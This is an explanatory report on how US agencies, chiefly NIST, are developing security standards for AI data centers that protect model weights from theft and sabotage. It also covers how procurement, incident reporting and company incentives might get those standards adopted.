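# NIST security standards for AI data centers, and the use of procurement and incident reporting to get them adopted

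## What is an AI data center, and who sets security rules for one in the United States?

An AI data center is a facility with large numbers of AI chips, where companies train AI models or run them for users. Frontier developers use clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). These facilities also hold model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Foreign states may want to steal the weights or disable the facility.

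The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, is mainly responsible for writing security guidance for AI data centers in the United States. The federal government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST published a first draft analysis in July 2026, but as of December 2026 nobody has finished a standard. NIST cannot require private companies to follow one. Other agencies have some power over companies, mainly through government purchasing and laws that require companies to report cyber incidents.

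### The parts of the facility

NIST's July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), divides an AI data center's computers into four zones, a scheme NIST first used for scientific supercomputers.

The computing zone holds the servers that train models and answer users' requests. Many of these servers contain accelerators, chips that do the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks much faster than ordinary processors. High-bandwidth memory next to the accelerator gives it fast access to the weights and other working data. The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so their weights are split across many, and the networks between the chips matter nearly as much as the chips. Links such as Nvidia's NVLink connect accelerators in the same rack, and networks such as InfiniBand connect the racks.

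The storage zone holds saved copies of models and training data, often huge quantities of raw video, audio and documents. Operators cannot isolate it completely because they bring in data from outside and sometimes share models with other parties. Many AI services also need to look up company documents or live databases before answering a question.

Users and administrators connect through the access zone, which links the facility to outside networks and checks each person's identity. Guo and Tomlinson give this zone a much larger role than it has in a supercomputer. A research supercomputer has a known list of users, whereas a facility that runs a public chatbot takes requests from almost anyone.

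Administrators use the management zone to schedule jobs, set up storage and networks, control user accounts and look for weaknesses. Servers usually have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets an administrator restart or reconfigure the machine remotely, even when the main system is off. An intruder who gains access to the management zone has an administrator's powers.

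Besides the computers, an AI data center includes the building and its perimeter, the power supply and the cooling. Industrial control computers, known as operational technology, run the power and cooling equipment. The accelerators give off so much heat that they cannot work for long without cooling. Guo and Tomlinson leave all of this, along with the supply chain and the staff, to a companion initiative. They also use "AI data center" to mean only the computing environment, so a reader can easily overestimate how much of the facility their draft covers.

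One company rarely controls every part of an AI data center. Google and Meta own many of the facilities where they train models. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on computers owned by cloud companies, which may lease their buildings from developers that specialize in land and power. At a large campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, the developer Crusoe built the site, Oracle leased it and supplied the computing, and OpenAI was the customer. In this kind of arrangement, the AI developer controls the model and its code, the cloud company controls the servers and the administrators' accounts, and the landlord may control the gates and the chillers. IAPS counts weaknesses for which several vendors and providers share responsibility among the most urgent to fix. A rule that applies only to "the operator" could miss some of the companies responsible for these weaknesses.

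### What an attacker could want

The weights are the obvious target for theft. IAPS puts the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and labor, and a thief can easily use a stolen copy. In the same report, IAPS calls weights uniquely defensible because of their size. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That is too much for anyone to memorize, and copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take almost four and a half hours, which gives a watchful defender some time to notice.

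Algorithms are harder to protect. The methods that make one company's training more efficient than another's can fit in a short document or in the memory of an engineer who changes jobs, and securing the data center won't stop them from leaking that way. Training data is bulky like the weights, but even a small part can be valuable to a thief if it contains customers' documents or private conversations.

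The sabotage IAPS has in mind targets AI systems that support military, industrial or infrastructure projects. An attacker could halt the work by shutting off the cooling, or quietly alter the training data so that the model misbehaves later. A company could lose weeks of training this way even if its weights were perfectly protected.

To describe how strong an attacker a facility can withstand, people in the field often use a scale from RAND, a US research organization. Sella Nevo and colleagues set it out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each security level (SL) corresponds to the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop:

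- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack whatever target is easiest.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: standard operations by the leading state hacking organizations.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The levels are terms for describing security and have no legal force. Nevo and colleagues designed them around the theft of model weights, so a facility that meets a high level might not withstand sabotage.

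### Guidelines, standards, contract terms and regulations

People use the word "standard" for documents with very different legal force.

A guideline is advice. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive systems, often publishes such advice with other agencies. In October 2026, it released ten practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions outside their users' intent (NSA, 2026). Its co-authors on the document included NIST's center for testing advanced AI, CAISSI, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. The agencies "strongly encourage" organizations to adopt the practices but do not require them to.

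A consensus standard is a text that companies, specialists and often governments agree on in a committee with fixed procedures. One example is ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Companies adopt it voluntarily and can hire an independent firm to certify that they meet it. Customers and insurers can then ask for that certification.

A contract term binds whoever signs the contract. The Department of Defense, which the current administration also calls the Department of War, requires many suppliers that hold sensitive unclassified information to follow SP 800-171, a set of security requirements from NIST. A company that does not want the work can ignore SP 800-171.

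A regulation binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they do business with the government, and the agency that issues it can impose penalties. For example, the Commerce Department's export regulations require a company to get a license to ship advanced AI chips to certain countries.

A document can move between these categories without being reworded. For example, NIST wrote SP 800-171 but had no power to impose it on companies. The Defense Department made it binding on its contractors by putting it into their contracts.

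### NIST's legal position

NIST is a measurement laboratory that also writes standards. It does not regulate private companies' security. Its authority over information security comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), under which it develops standards and guidelines for federal information systems, including minimum requirements. The Secretary of Commerce issues short, binding standards that require agencies to select controls from SP 800-53, NIST's long catalogue of security and privacy controls. A control is a specific safeguard, such as two-person approval or encrypted storage. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, reinforces this requirement with its own policy.

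FISMA excludes national security systems, which are roughly those that handle classified information, intelligence work, or military command and weapons. NIST's standards apply to these systems only if the officials in charge of them expressly approve. The interagency Committee on National Security Systems sets their rules, with NSA in a leading role. The committee based its rules on SP 800-53, so the exclusion affects who chooses the safeguards more than which safeguards are chosen.

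For everyone else, use of NIST's publications is voluntary, and Guo and Tomlinson's draft includes the usual sentence to that effect.

Suppose a company trains its next model in one hall of a data center, runs a public chatbot in another, and sells an AI service to a federal agency from a third. FISMA does not cover the training or the chatbot, but it can cover the agency's service, because agencies must also secure systems that contractors run for them. If the customer were an intelligence agency, the rules for national security systems would probably apply instead. No federal security standard applies to the training hall, even though the unreleased model's weights may be the most valuable in the building.

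President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI and security kept the same divisions. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists national security systems, Defense Department systems and civilian federal systems separately. The order, published in the Federal Register (2026), gave the Committee on National Security Systems 30 days to act on its share. It also assigned tasks to the Treasury and, through CISA, to the Department of Homeland Security, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), a summary by ANSI, the private institute that coordinates U.S. standards work. The measures include new cybersecurity guidance and a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

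### Who does what

Eight bodies matter most for AI data centers. The three not yet named are NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which does the agency's computer security work; the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies; and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office.

| Body | What it does | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|
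| NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Writes security standards and guidelines for federal systems | Federal agencies, except for national security systems |
| CAISSI, also at NIST | Tests AI models under voluntary agreements; helps to write guidelines | Nobody |
| NSA | Protects national security systems; publishes advice through its Super Intelligence Security Center | Agencies that run national security systems |
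| CISA | Helps to defend civilian agencies and critical infrastructure; will collect incident reports under a 2022 law, CIRCIA | Civilian agencies, and some companies once the reporting rule takes effect |
| Department of Defense | Secures its own systems; sets security terms for suppliers | Its contractors |
| OMB | Sets information security policy for agencies | Federal agencies |
| GSA | Buys for agencies; runs FedRAMP, the program that clears cloud services for federal use | Companies that sell to agencies |
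| Bureau of Industry and Security | Licenses exports of advanced chips | Exporters, and foreign buyers through license conditions |

The bodies with the most technical knowledge of AI and data centers mostly lack power over companies. The July draft came from NIST, where Guo works in the Information Technology Laboratory and Tomlinson works in the center that is now CAISSI. Neither the laboratory nor the center can require a private data center to adopt the result.

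An industry body may also come to set security rules. In October 2026 the White House launched a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out an accord with six leading AI developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the plan, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Such a body might work faster than a government agency, but its members would be writing rules for themselves.

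### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

CAISSI has had three names in about three years. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, quoted Lutnick's pledge that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" and the assurance that the center would keep commercial AI secure. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the next day, found that language somewhat contradictory.

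The center's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

The latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, almost certainly follows from an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House announced the order in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. NIST edited its general web page on AI the next day, and the page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017).

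The July draft still used the name CAISI. NSA's October 20 release used the new name, as did a November 24 NIST notice, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The name therefore changed between late July and October 20, most likely in the three weeks after the order.

The center has had no power to compel companies under any of its three names. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and help for industry to develop voluntary standards. It also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments as part of the center's job. The page mentions the security of AI systems but has no separate entry for the buildings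 that house them. The center works on data center security through its joint work with the Information Technology Laboratory.

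## Why might companies spend too little on security?

NIST's lack of power over private companies would matter less if companies secured their AI data centers well without government pressure. They may not, because a company that suffers a breach bears only part of the harm and so has reason to pay for only part of the protection. Economists call the rest of the harm an externality, a cost of a decision that falls on people who did not make it.

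### Who bears the cost of a breach

The argument dates back to at least 2001, when *Why Information Security is Hard*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, blamed insecurity on perverse incentives at least as much as on weak technology. Anderson and Moore later compared insecurity to air pollution, because people who connect insecure machines to the internet do not bear the full consequences. Anderson wrote in *The Threat* that "things break" when one person guards a system and another bears the losses if it fails.

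IAPS expects private firms to underinvest in security because they do not bear the harm that model theft does to national security and competitors. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a frontier model, the developer still has its own copy and can keep selling access. It loses money mainly if the thief, or someone the thief shares the weights with, starts competing for its customers. The United States could lose far more if the foreign government uses the model for hacking or weapons research, and other American AI companies could lose part of their lead. With sabotage, the company's interests are closer to the public's, since the company itself loses the ruined training run or the customers of a broken service.

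A company can avoid even some of its own share of the harm if nobody hears about the theft. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in *Why Security Comes First* that a company with lax security may never discover a theft. Even if it does, the public may not find out. OpenAI, for example, did not notify the authorities about a breach in 2023.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company can buy a $300 million safeguard that cuts the chance of a breach from 20% to 10%. A breach would cost society $5 billion, of which the company would bear $1 billion. The safeguard's value is the reduction in the chance of a breach multiplied by the loss from a breach, which is $100 million for the company and $500 million for society. The company therefore has no financial reason to buy the safeguard, even though its value to society exceeds its price.

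| | Company | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a breach | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Value of the safeguard (10% of that loss) | $100 million | $500 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $300 million | $300 million |
| Net result of buying it | $200 million loss | $200 million gain |

The company does not buy the safeguard, although society would be better off if it did.

A government contract open only to companies with the safeguard would change the decision if it brought in more than $200 million in profit that the company could not have earned without the safeguard. A $1 billion contract with a 15% profit margin would bring in $150 million, which is too little.

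Requiring the company to disclose breaches could also change the decision, because disclosure may lead to lost customers, a lower share price or lawsuits. But the company's own loss from a breach would have to rise from $1 billion to more than $3 billion before a safeguard that cut the chance of a breach by ten percentage points was worth more to the company than its $300 million cost. A confidential report to an agency would probably add much less to that loss than a public announcement. A disclosure rule could also be combined with a contract. If disclosure raised the company's loss to $2 billion, the safeguard would be worth $200 million to the company, and the contract would need to bring in only a little over $100 million.

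Courts could instead make the company pay for all the harm it causes to others. With full liability, the safeguard would be worth $500 million to the company, so the company would buy it. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and its victims bear any harm it cannot pay for. Lawfare, a law and security publication, calls this the judgment-proof problem. If the company in the example could pay only $2.5 billion in total, the safeguard would be worth at most $250 million to it, even with full liability.

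Real companies cannot make this calculation precisely, because nobody knows the true chance of a breach or how much a particular safeguard would reduce it. A security chief who asks for $300 million is therefore asking the company to spend a known amount to prevent a loss that might never happen.

### Why good security earns so little

A company might still buy the safeguard if its customers paid extra for it, but most customers cannot see what they would be paying for. Someone choosing between two chatbots can compare the answers and the prices, but can't check who has administrator access to the servers. When buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they won't pay more for the good ones. Economists call this a "lemons market", after the slang for a bad used car. Anderson and Moore saw aspects of a lemons market in many kinds of software.

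Certification could help, and IAPS recommends a standard for AI data centers partly so that companies can prove their security to investors, insurers and customers. But some evaluation schemes are so badly run that the products they approve are less secure than random ones, according to a passage quoted in *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007).

Security also slows work. A developer can make its weights harder to steal by giving fewer employees access to them, but some of the employees who lose access need the weights for their research. Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company that sharply tightens security on its own will do research and ship products more slowly. Suppose that, in the invented example, the delay shifted $100 million of profit to a rival. The company would then need more than $300 million from the contract. Society would lose much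 less from the delay than the company would, because the rival would earn that $100 million.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) write that developers may hold back on security if they believe their peers are doing so. They argue that common requirements can ease this problem, as long as each company trusts that its rivals have to meet them too.

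The incentives are even weaker when the companies that would pay for security are not the ones a theft would hurt most. In a side-channel attack, a spy measures a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. The chip maker would have to pay for a safer design, and the data center's operator might have to pay for shielding, while the AI developer that rents the servers would suffer most from the theft. The developer could offer the others more money for better protection, but it would struggle to check what it was getting because chip makers keep their designs secret. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against these attacks, and that this secrecy makes the hardware difficult for independent researchers to study.

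Delay can make a safeguard more expensive. IAPS argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include in a data center's design than to add afterward, and that some must be there from the start. Operators are building quickly. In the United States, they increased spending on physical assets by 40% from 2022 to 2024 and planned to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the safeguard in the example cost $600 million to add to a finished building, it would no longer be worth buying, even for society as a whole.

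### The case for relying on the market

Some people think companies already have enough reason to protect themselves, a view that Mitch and colleagues describe before giving their doubts about it. The leading developers own valuable intellectual property and have reputations to lose. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has reason to guard the weights even if no regulator requires it. Many also have the money and technical staff to secure their systems without the government's help.

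Competition might even improve security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies use "market-like forces" to change the rest of the industry. He asks new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Job candidates may know more than customers about how a company works, so pressure from recruits could partly make up for the lemons problem. But Amodei's company benefits from a reputation for responsibility, and he does not say that any of the practices concerned security. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

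Mandates also have drawbacks, because they can become outdated. Mitch and colleagues report that the Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without reviewing or updating its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants, and that some plants found the standards no longer applied to them. AI hardware changes much faster than chemical plants do, so a rule that required a particular safeguard in 2026 could leave companies paying for it long after attackers had found a way around it.

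Strict rules can also favor large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more sales. The rules could also slow American developers while Chinese competitors faced no similar ones. A size threshold would deal with part of this problem. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a proposal for binding rules, includes a threshold of $1 billion a year in AI research and development spending. That would exempt a startup, but it would not settle what to require of a small data center company whose tenant is a very large AI developer.

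Nor does government control guarantee good security. Foreign hackers frequently break into even high-security government systems, as IAPS acknowledges.

Much of the disagreement is about the $5 billion in the invented example. If a breach would do little harm outside the company, the company can probably judge well enough what to spend. Mitch and colleagues point out that, unlike nuclear energy or electric power, AI has little precedent to show how a private company's security failure could cause great harm to society. People who expect catastrophic harm will therefore accept much stricter rules than people who do not.

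### What companies have promised and what they have done

Several leading developers have promised, in published frameworks, to strengthen security as their models become more capable. Mitch and colleagues report that Google did so after finding that a version of Gemini was approaching the point where it could help users carry out damaging cyberattacks. But nobody can legally enforce these promises. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also base their frameworks on a mixture of standards, including SP 800-53 and RAND's work on model weights, and plan to use different controls. Customers would therefore find it hard to tell from the frameworks which company is the most secure.

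Anthropic's detailed account of its own promises and how they changed includes good evidence for the view that the market gives companies enough reason to invest in security. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to adding safeguards once its models reached certain levels of capability. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include security controls against the theft of model weights. It did this alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", as Anthropic (2026) later wrote.

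However, Anthropic had made its security standard easier to meet earlier that month. The standard had required Anthropic to stop all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14, Anthropic widened the exception to cover all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It disclosed the change and called it minor, but a thief with an employee's access is one of the harder threats for a data center to stop. Companies that write their own standards can loosen them in this way shortly before they have to comply.

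In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the promise with a list of plans for the company and a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations include security roughly at RAND's SL4, the level meant to protect against leading state hackers, once models can significantly help expert-backed teams to make new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because of a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused to add protections while others continued.

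Anthropic's two decisions fit the economic argument fairly well. The company paid for protection against most thieves on its own, but would not promise protection against foreign states unless its competitors provided it too. But cost and competition may not explain the whole shortfall. In announcing the new policy, Anthropic quoted RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community, so a larger contract would not be enough for a company to reach that level now.

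Anthropic has delayed some of its security goals, which it last revised on October 19, 2026. In May, it postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research from May 15 to September 30 so that it could concentrate on a long list of more ordinary improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments, mostly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, but had not focused on corresponding physical security. It now plans to make most of the ordinary improvements by July 2027, and has added the physical security of data centers to the list as it builds more of its own. It says it cannot assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

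Anthropic has also given up time for security. On November 30, 2026, it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to make the weights harder to steal, and said it was moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But the company had been on the stock market for less than a month, and one morning's trading is not enough to tell whether investors were rewarding better security or something else. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei describing earlier postponements of releases and internal use as "costly delays".

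Despite these steps, Amodei does not want to rely on voluntary action, and he does not think the threat of lawsuits is enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's call for regulation in addition to liability, and agrees. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's proposed rules include security requirements for model weights and infrastructure. A company that expected the market to pay for enough security would have less reason to ask for such requirements. But a company could also have a selfish reason to ask, since rules it already nearly meets would cost its rivals more.

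## What do existing standards cover, and what does NIST's draft for AI data centers add?

The leading AI developers use a mixture of existing security standards. But those standards were designed for ordinary offices, websites and business databases, and AI data centers differ from these in ways that matter for security. NIST usually adapts SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, for unusual kinds of systems. It has finished an adaptation for supercomputers and is working on several for AI software. For AI data centers, it has so far published only a draft of the analysis that comes before an adaptation.

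### How SP 800-53 works

The current edition, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), covers dangers ranging from hostile attacks and foreign intelligence services to human error and natural disasters. NIST groups the controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control or PE for physical and environmental protection. Many controls have optional additions called enhancements, which are numbered in parentheses. AC-2, for example, requires an organization to manage its user accounts, and the enhancement AC-2(12) requires it to monitor them for unusual activity.

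An agency starts by rating how much harm a breach of its system would do. The rating is low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, and high for severe or catastrophic harm. A companion document, SP 800-53B, lists NIST's starting set of controls for each rating, called a baseline. The moderate baseline has 287 controls, counting enhancements, according to Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*. The high baseline has 370, according to an online listing, myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*. AC-2(12), which covers monitoring accounts for unusual activity, is only in the high baseline, although such monitoring is an obvious way to catch an employee who is copying model weights.

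The agency then tailors the baseline by removing controls that do not apply, adding others it needs, and filling in details that NIST left blank, such as how often to do something.

The rating is less reliable when a private company adopts SP 800-53 voluntarily and rates itself. NIST intends the controls to protect other organizations and the nation as well as the organization that uses them. But a company bears only part of the harm from a breach, so it may give its model weights a moderate rating when the rest of the country would want a high one.

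### How an overlay adapts the catalogue

An overlay is a set of controls already tailored to one kind of system, so that each organization with such a system does not have to repeat the work. Whoever writes an overlay can choose controls from the catalogue, change their wording, add advice and fill in details the controls leave blank. NIST does not require organizations to use the overlays it is writing for AI.

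In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an outline of how it tailors security controls to particular uses of AI. It first takes known attacks on AI from a list it maintains and matches them with the controls that counter them. It then assumes that an organization has adopted the moderate baseline and notes which of those controls the organization should already have. Finally, it tailors the controls to the particular use.

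The table below shows how control RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, changes. The last row is an invented example of what an overlay for AI data centers could add.

| Stage | What RA-5 requires |
|---|---|
| Catalogue | Scan the system and its applications as often as the organization decides, and when someone reports a new vulnerability that may affect them |
| Moderate baseline | The same; every system with a moderate rating needs this control |
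| NIST's AI outline | Scan when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that the organization sets according to risk |
| Invented data center version | Scan the firmware of every server's management controller weekly, and again before a new customer uses the server |

The outline also advises organizations to include machine-learning libraries and model files in their scans. It improves on the catalogue in that an assessor could check whether a company scanned its system after changing the model, but the organization still decides how often to scan between changes. The catalogue also leaves blank how quickly to fix a vulnerability, and the outline does not fill this in. Guo and Tomlinson warn in their July 2026 draft that the average time between the announcement of a vulnerability and the first real attack has fallen greatly since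 2018, which makes that deadline more important.

An overlay can also be a poor fit for a system it was not written for. The January outline is for predictive AI, and its two examples are forecasting when machinery will need maintenance and screening job applicants. It includes SC-7(10), a control against removing data from a system, but applies it when a model is in use or under maintenance, not during training. NIST reasons that theft may have less impact during development. That may be true of résumé-screening software, but in a data center that trains frontier models, a thief who copies the weights near the end of training gets a model that its developer has not yet released.

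### Four other general standards

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 lists results that a security program should achieve, under the headings govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover, and lets each organization choose its own safeguards. SP 800-171 adapts part of SP 800-53's moderate baseline to keep sensitive government information confidential on contractors' computers. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to have a system for identifying its risks and choosing controls to address them, so two certified companies can have quite different safeguards. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service provider's controls. Cloud companies often show these reports to their customers.

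### Where these standards fail in a training cluster

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares these standards and SP 800-53 with the needs of a data center that a single company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It concludes that the most common standards were not designed for AI training. Many of their controls still apply, according to the survey, and the problems come from the standards' assumptions about computer networks and about what needs protecting.

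One assumption is that defenders can inspect traffic at a boundary. An ordinary company puts firewalls where its network meets the internet, and often between departments. In a training cluster, most traffic stays inside because the accelerators constantly exchange results. They often use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without going through the operating system. These networks lack the usual inspection points, and a device that slowed the traffic would slow the training. An intruder who controls one server might therefore face few obstacles in reaching others.

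Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security data centers could still limit how fast data enters and leaves. At ten megabits per second, the two-terabyte model in the earlier example would take more than 18 days to copy.

Existing standards also do not adequately cover who can read or alter checkpoints, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the operator saves during training so that a failure does not destroy weeks of work. Anyone who gains access to a checkpoint can take the model's weights. Hardware in the largest facilities fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, so operators have good reason to save checkpoints often. The Foundation recommends treating the places that hold them as highly privileged systems, which a company could do without waiting for a new standard.

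The management network also needs more protection than it would in an office, because an intruder on it can reach servers across the whole cluster. The Foundation would put it in Tier 0, the most sensitive class of network, isolate it from other networks, and restrict the use of baseboard management controllers to access servers remotely.

Operators may also hesitate to respond to an attack. If a cluster had 100,000 accelerators and an hour on each were worth $2, shutting it down to investigate a suspicious event would cost $4.8 million a day. If the alarm turned out to be false, the security team would have trouble justifying the next shutdown. The Foundation recommends separate response plans for stolen weights, poisoned checkpoints and manipulated training data. Companies do not yet have a common vocabulary for these events.

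The security of the building matters more when the attacker is a foreign state. Few data center standards, except those for facilities that handle classified information, require enough protection against spies who pick up electromagnetic emissions. Buyers also have little power to demand safer hardware, because only a few companies make the specialized parts.

The Foundation suggests that, until a dedicated standard exists, operators start with the high baseline and write an overlay for AI training. NIST assumed the moderate baseline in its January outline, as it did for supercomputers, but it has asked for comments on that assumption and says it will reconsider it. The moderate baseline suits a much wider range of organizations, but the high baseline seems better for a frontier developer, since the theft of its model weights could severely harm national security. Even the high baseline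 would not close the gaps in accelerator networks and checkpoints.

The survey leaves out data centers that several customers share or that run models for the public. Those uses add risks, and NIST's July draft covers them in more detail.

### NIST's AI overlays and its Cyber AI Profile

NIST called its overlay project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until October 20, 2026, when it replaced "Securing AI" with "Super Intelligence" and shortened the name to COSIS. It plans overlays for five uses: adapting and using generative AI, using predictive AI, using a single AI agent, using several agents together, and developing AI.

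The project is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for public comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST promised drafts of an overview and the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter, which ended on June 30, 2026. In early December, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed only the August 2025 concept paper and the January outline. NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources.

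NIST may also have to redo some of the work, because the outline matches controls to the 2025 edition of its list of attacks on AI. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition, which concentrates on attacks on AI agents and is open for comment until December 18.

The planned overlays protect AI systems and assume that the organization has already secured the computers those systems run on, so none of them is a data center standard. Most are for organizations that use AI, such as an employer with a hiring tool. The overlay for developers could come closest, because the project covers model weights, but a developer often rents its computers from a cloud company and cannot change how the building works. NIST could still use the same method to write an overlay for data centers. Even the predictive AI outline lists automatic voltage controls and alarms for environmental conditions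 as possible additions.

The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) is even less specific. It applies the Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defense and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until January 30, 2026 (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025). The framework describes results and leaves the choice of safeguards open, so a security chief could use the profile to set goals for a company's security program, but an assessor could not use it to judge whether a data center's locks, networks and servers were good enough.

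### From supercomputers to AI data centers

For the data center itself, NIST started with its work on supercomputers, which also connect thousands of processors with fast networks. In February 2024, NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024), or SP 800-223, introduced the four zones and analyzed the threats to a supercomputer. NIST released a draft of the overlay, SP 800-234, in May 2025, and Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version a year later.

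The overlay tailors 60 controls, and in the 2025 draft it left about four-fifths of the moderate baseline unchanged. Tailoring by zone avoids safeguards that would slow the whole machine. For example, the overlay adds guidance on administrators' remote access for the management zone only. For the computing zone, it adds guidance only on SC-4, a control that stops one user from reading information that another has left in shared equipment.

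An AI overlay could reuse some of this. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an accelerator's memory may still hold one customer's data when the next customer starts using it, which is the kind of leak SC-4 addresses. Other parts would need new work. Guo and colleagues left every incident response control unchanged for supercomputers in the 2025 draft, but the Foundation for American Innovation thinks AI incidents need their own response plans. Guo and colleagues also wrote that a supercomputer with multiple tenants, meaning separate customers who share its equipment, may need its own overlay, and many AI data centers have multiple tenants.

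The July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, corresponds to the first of those two stages. In it, Guo and Tomlinson describe how AI data centers differ from supercomputers, and they intend their analysis as the basis for later security guidelines. NIST took 27 months to go from a finished supercomputer analysis to a finished overlay. At the same pace, an overlay for AI data centers would arrive in 2029 at the earliest, because NIST has not yet finished the analysis. NIST could work faster this time by reusing the supercomputer overlay, but AI hardware and software change faster than most of what it has covered before.

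The zones have the same names as in a supercomputer, but some have new functions. The access zone usually contains an AI gateway, which receives requests from users and other programs, filters them and sends them to the right servers. Data transfer nodes move large amounts of data between the facility's storage and outside sources, so they need close monitoring. The management zone handles more monitoring because an AI data center has more users and exchanges more data with outsiders than a supercomputer does. A security operations center, a team that looks for attacks and responds to them, often does this monitoring.

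### The main threats in NIST's draft

Guo and Tomlinson place attacks on firmware among the most serious threats. Firmware is the built-in software that starts a component and runs beneath the operating system. An attacker might enter a baseboard management controller through a badly protected remote interface and use it to install altered startup firmware on the server. That firmware would remain even if the operator discovered the intrusion, erased the server and reinstalled the operating system, and it can survive even a new hard drive. Some cloud companies also give a customer full control of a physical machine, and a malicious customer could leave altered firmware behind for whoever rents it next.

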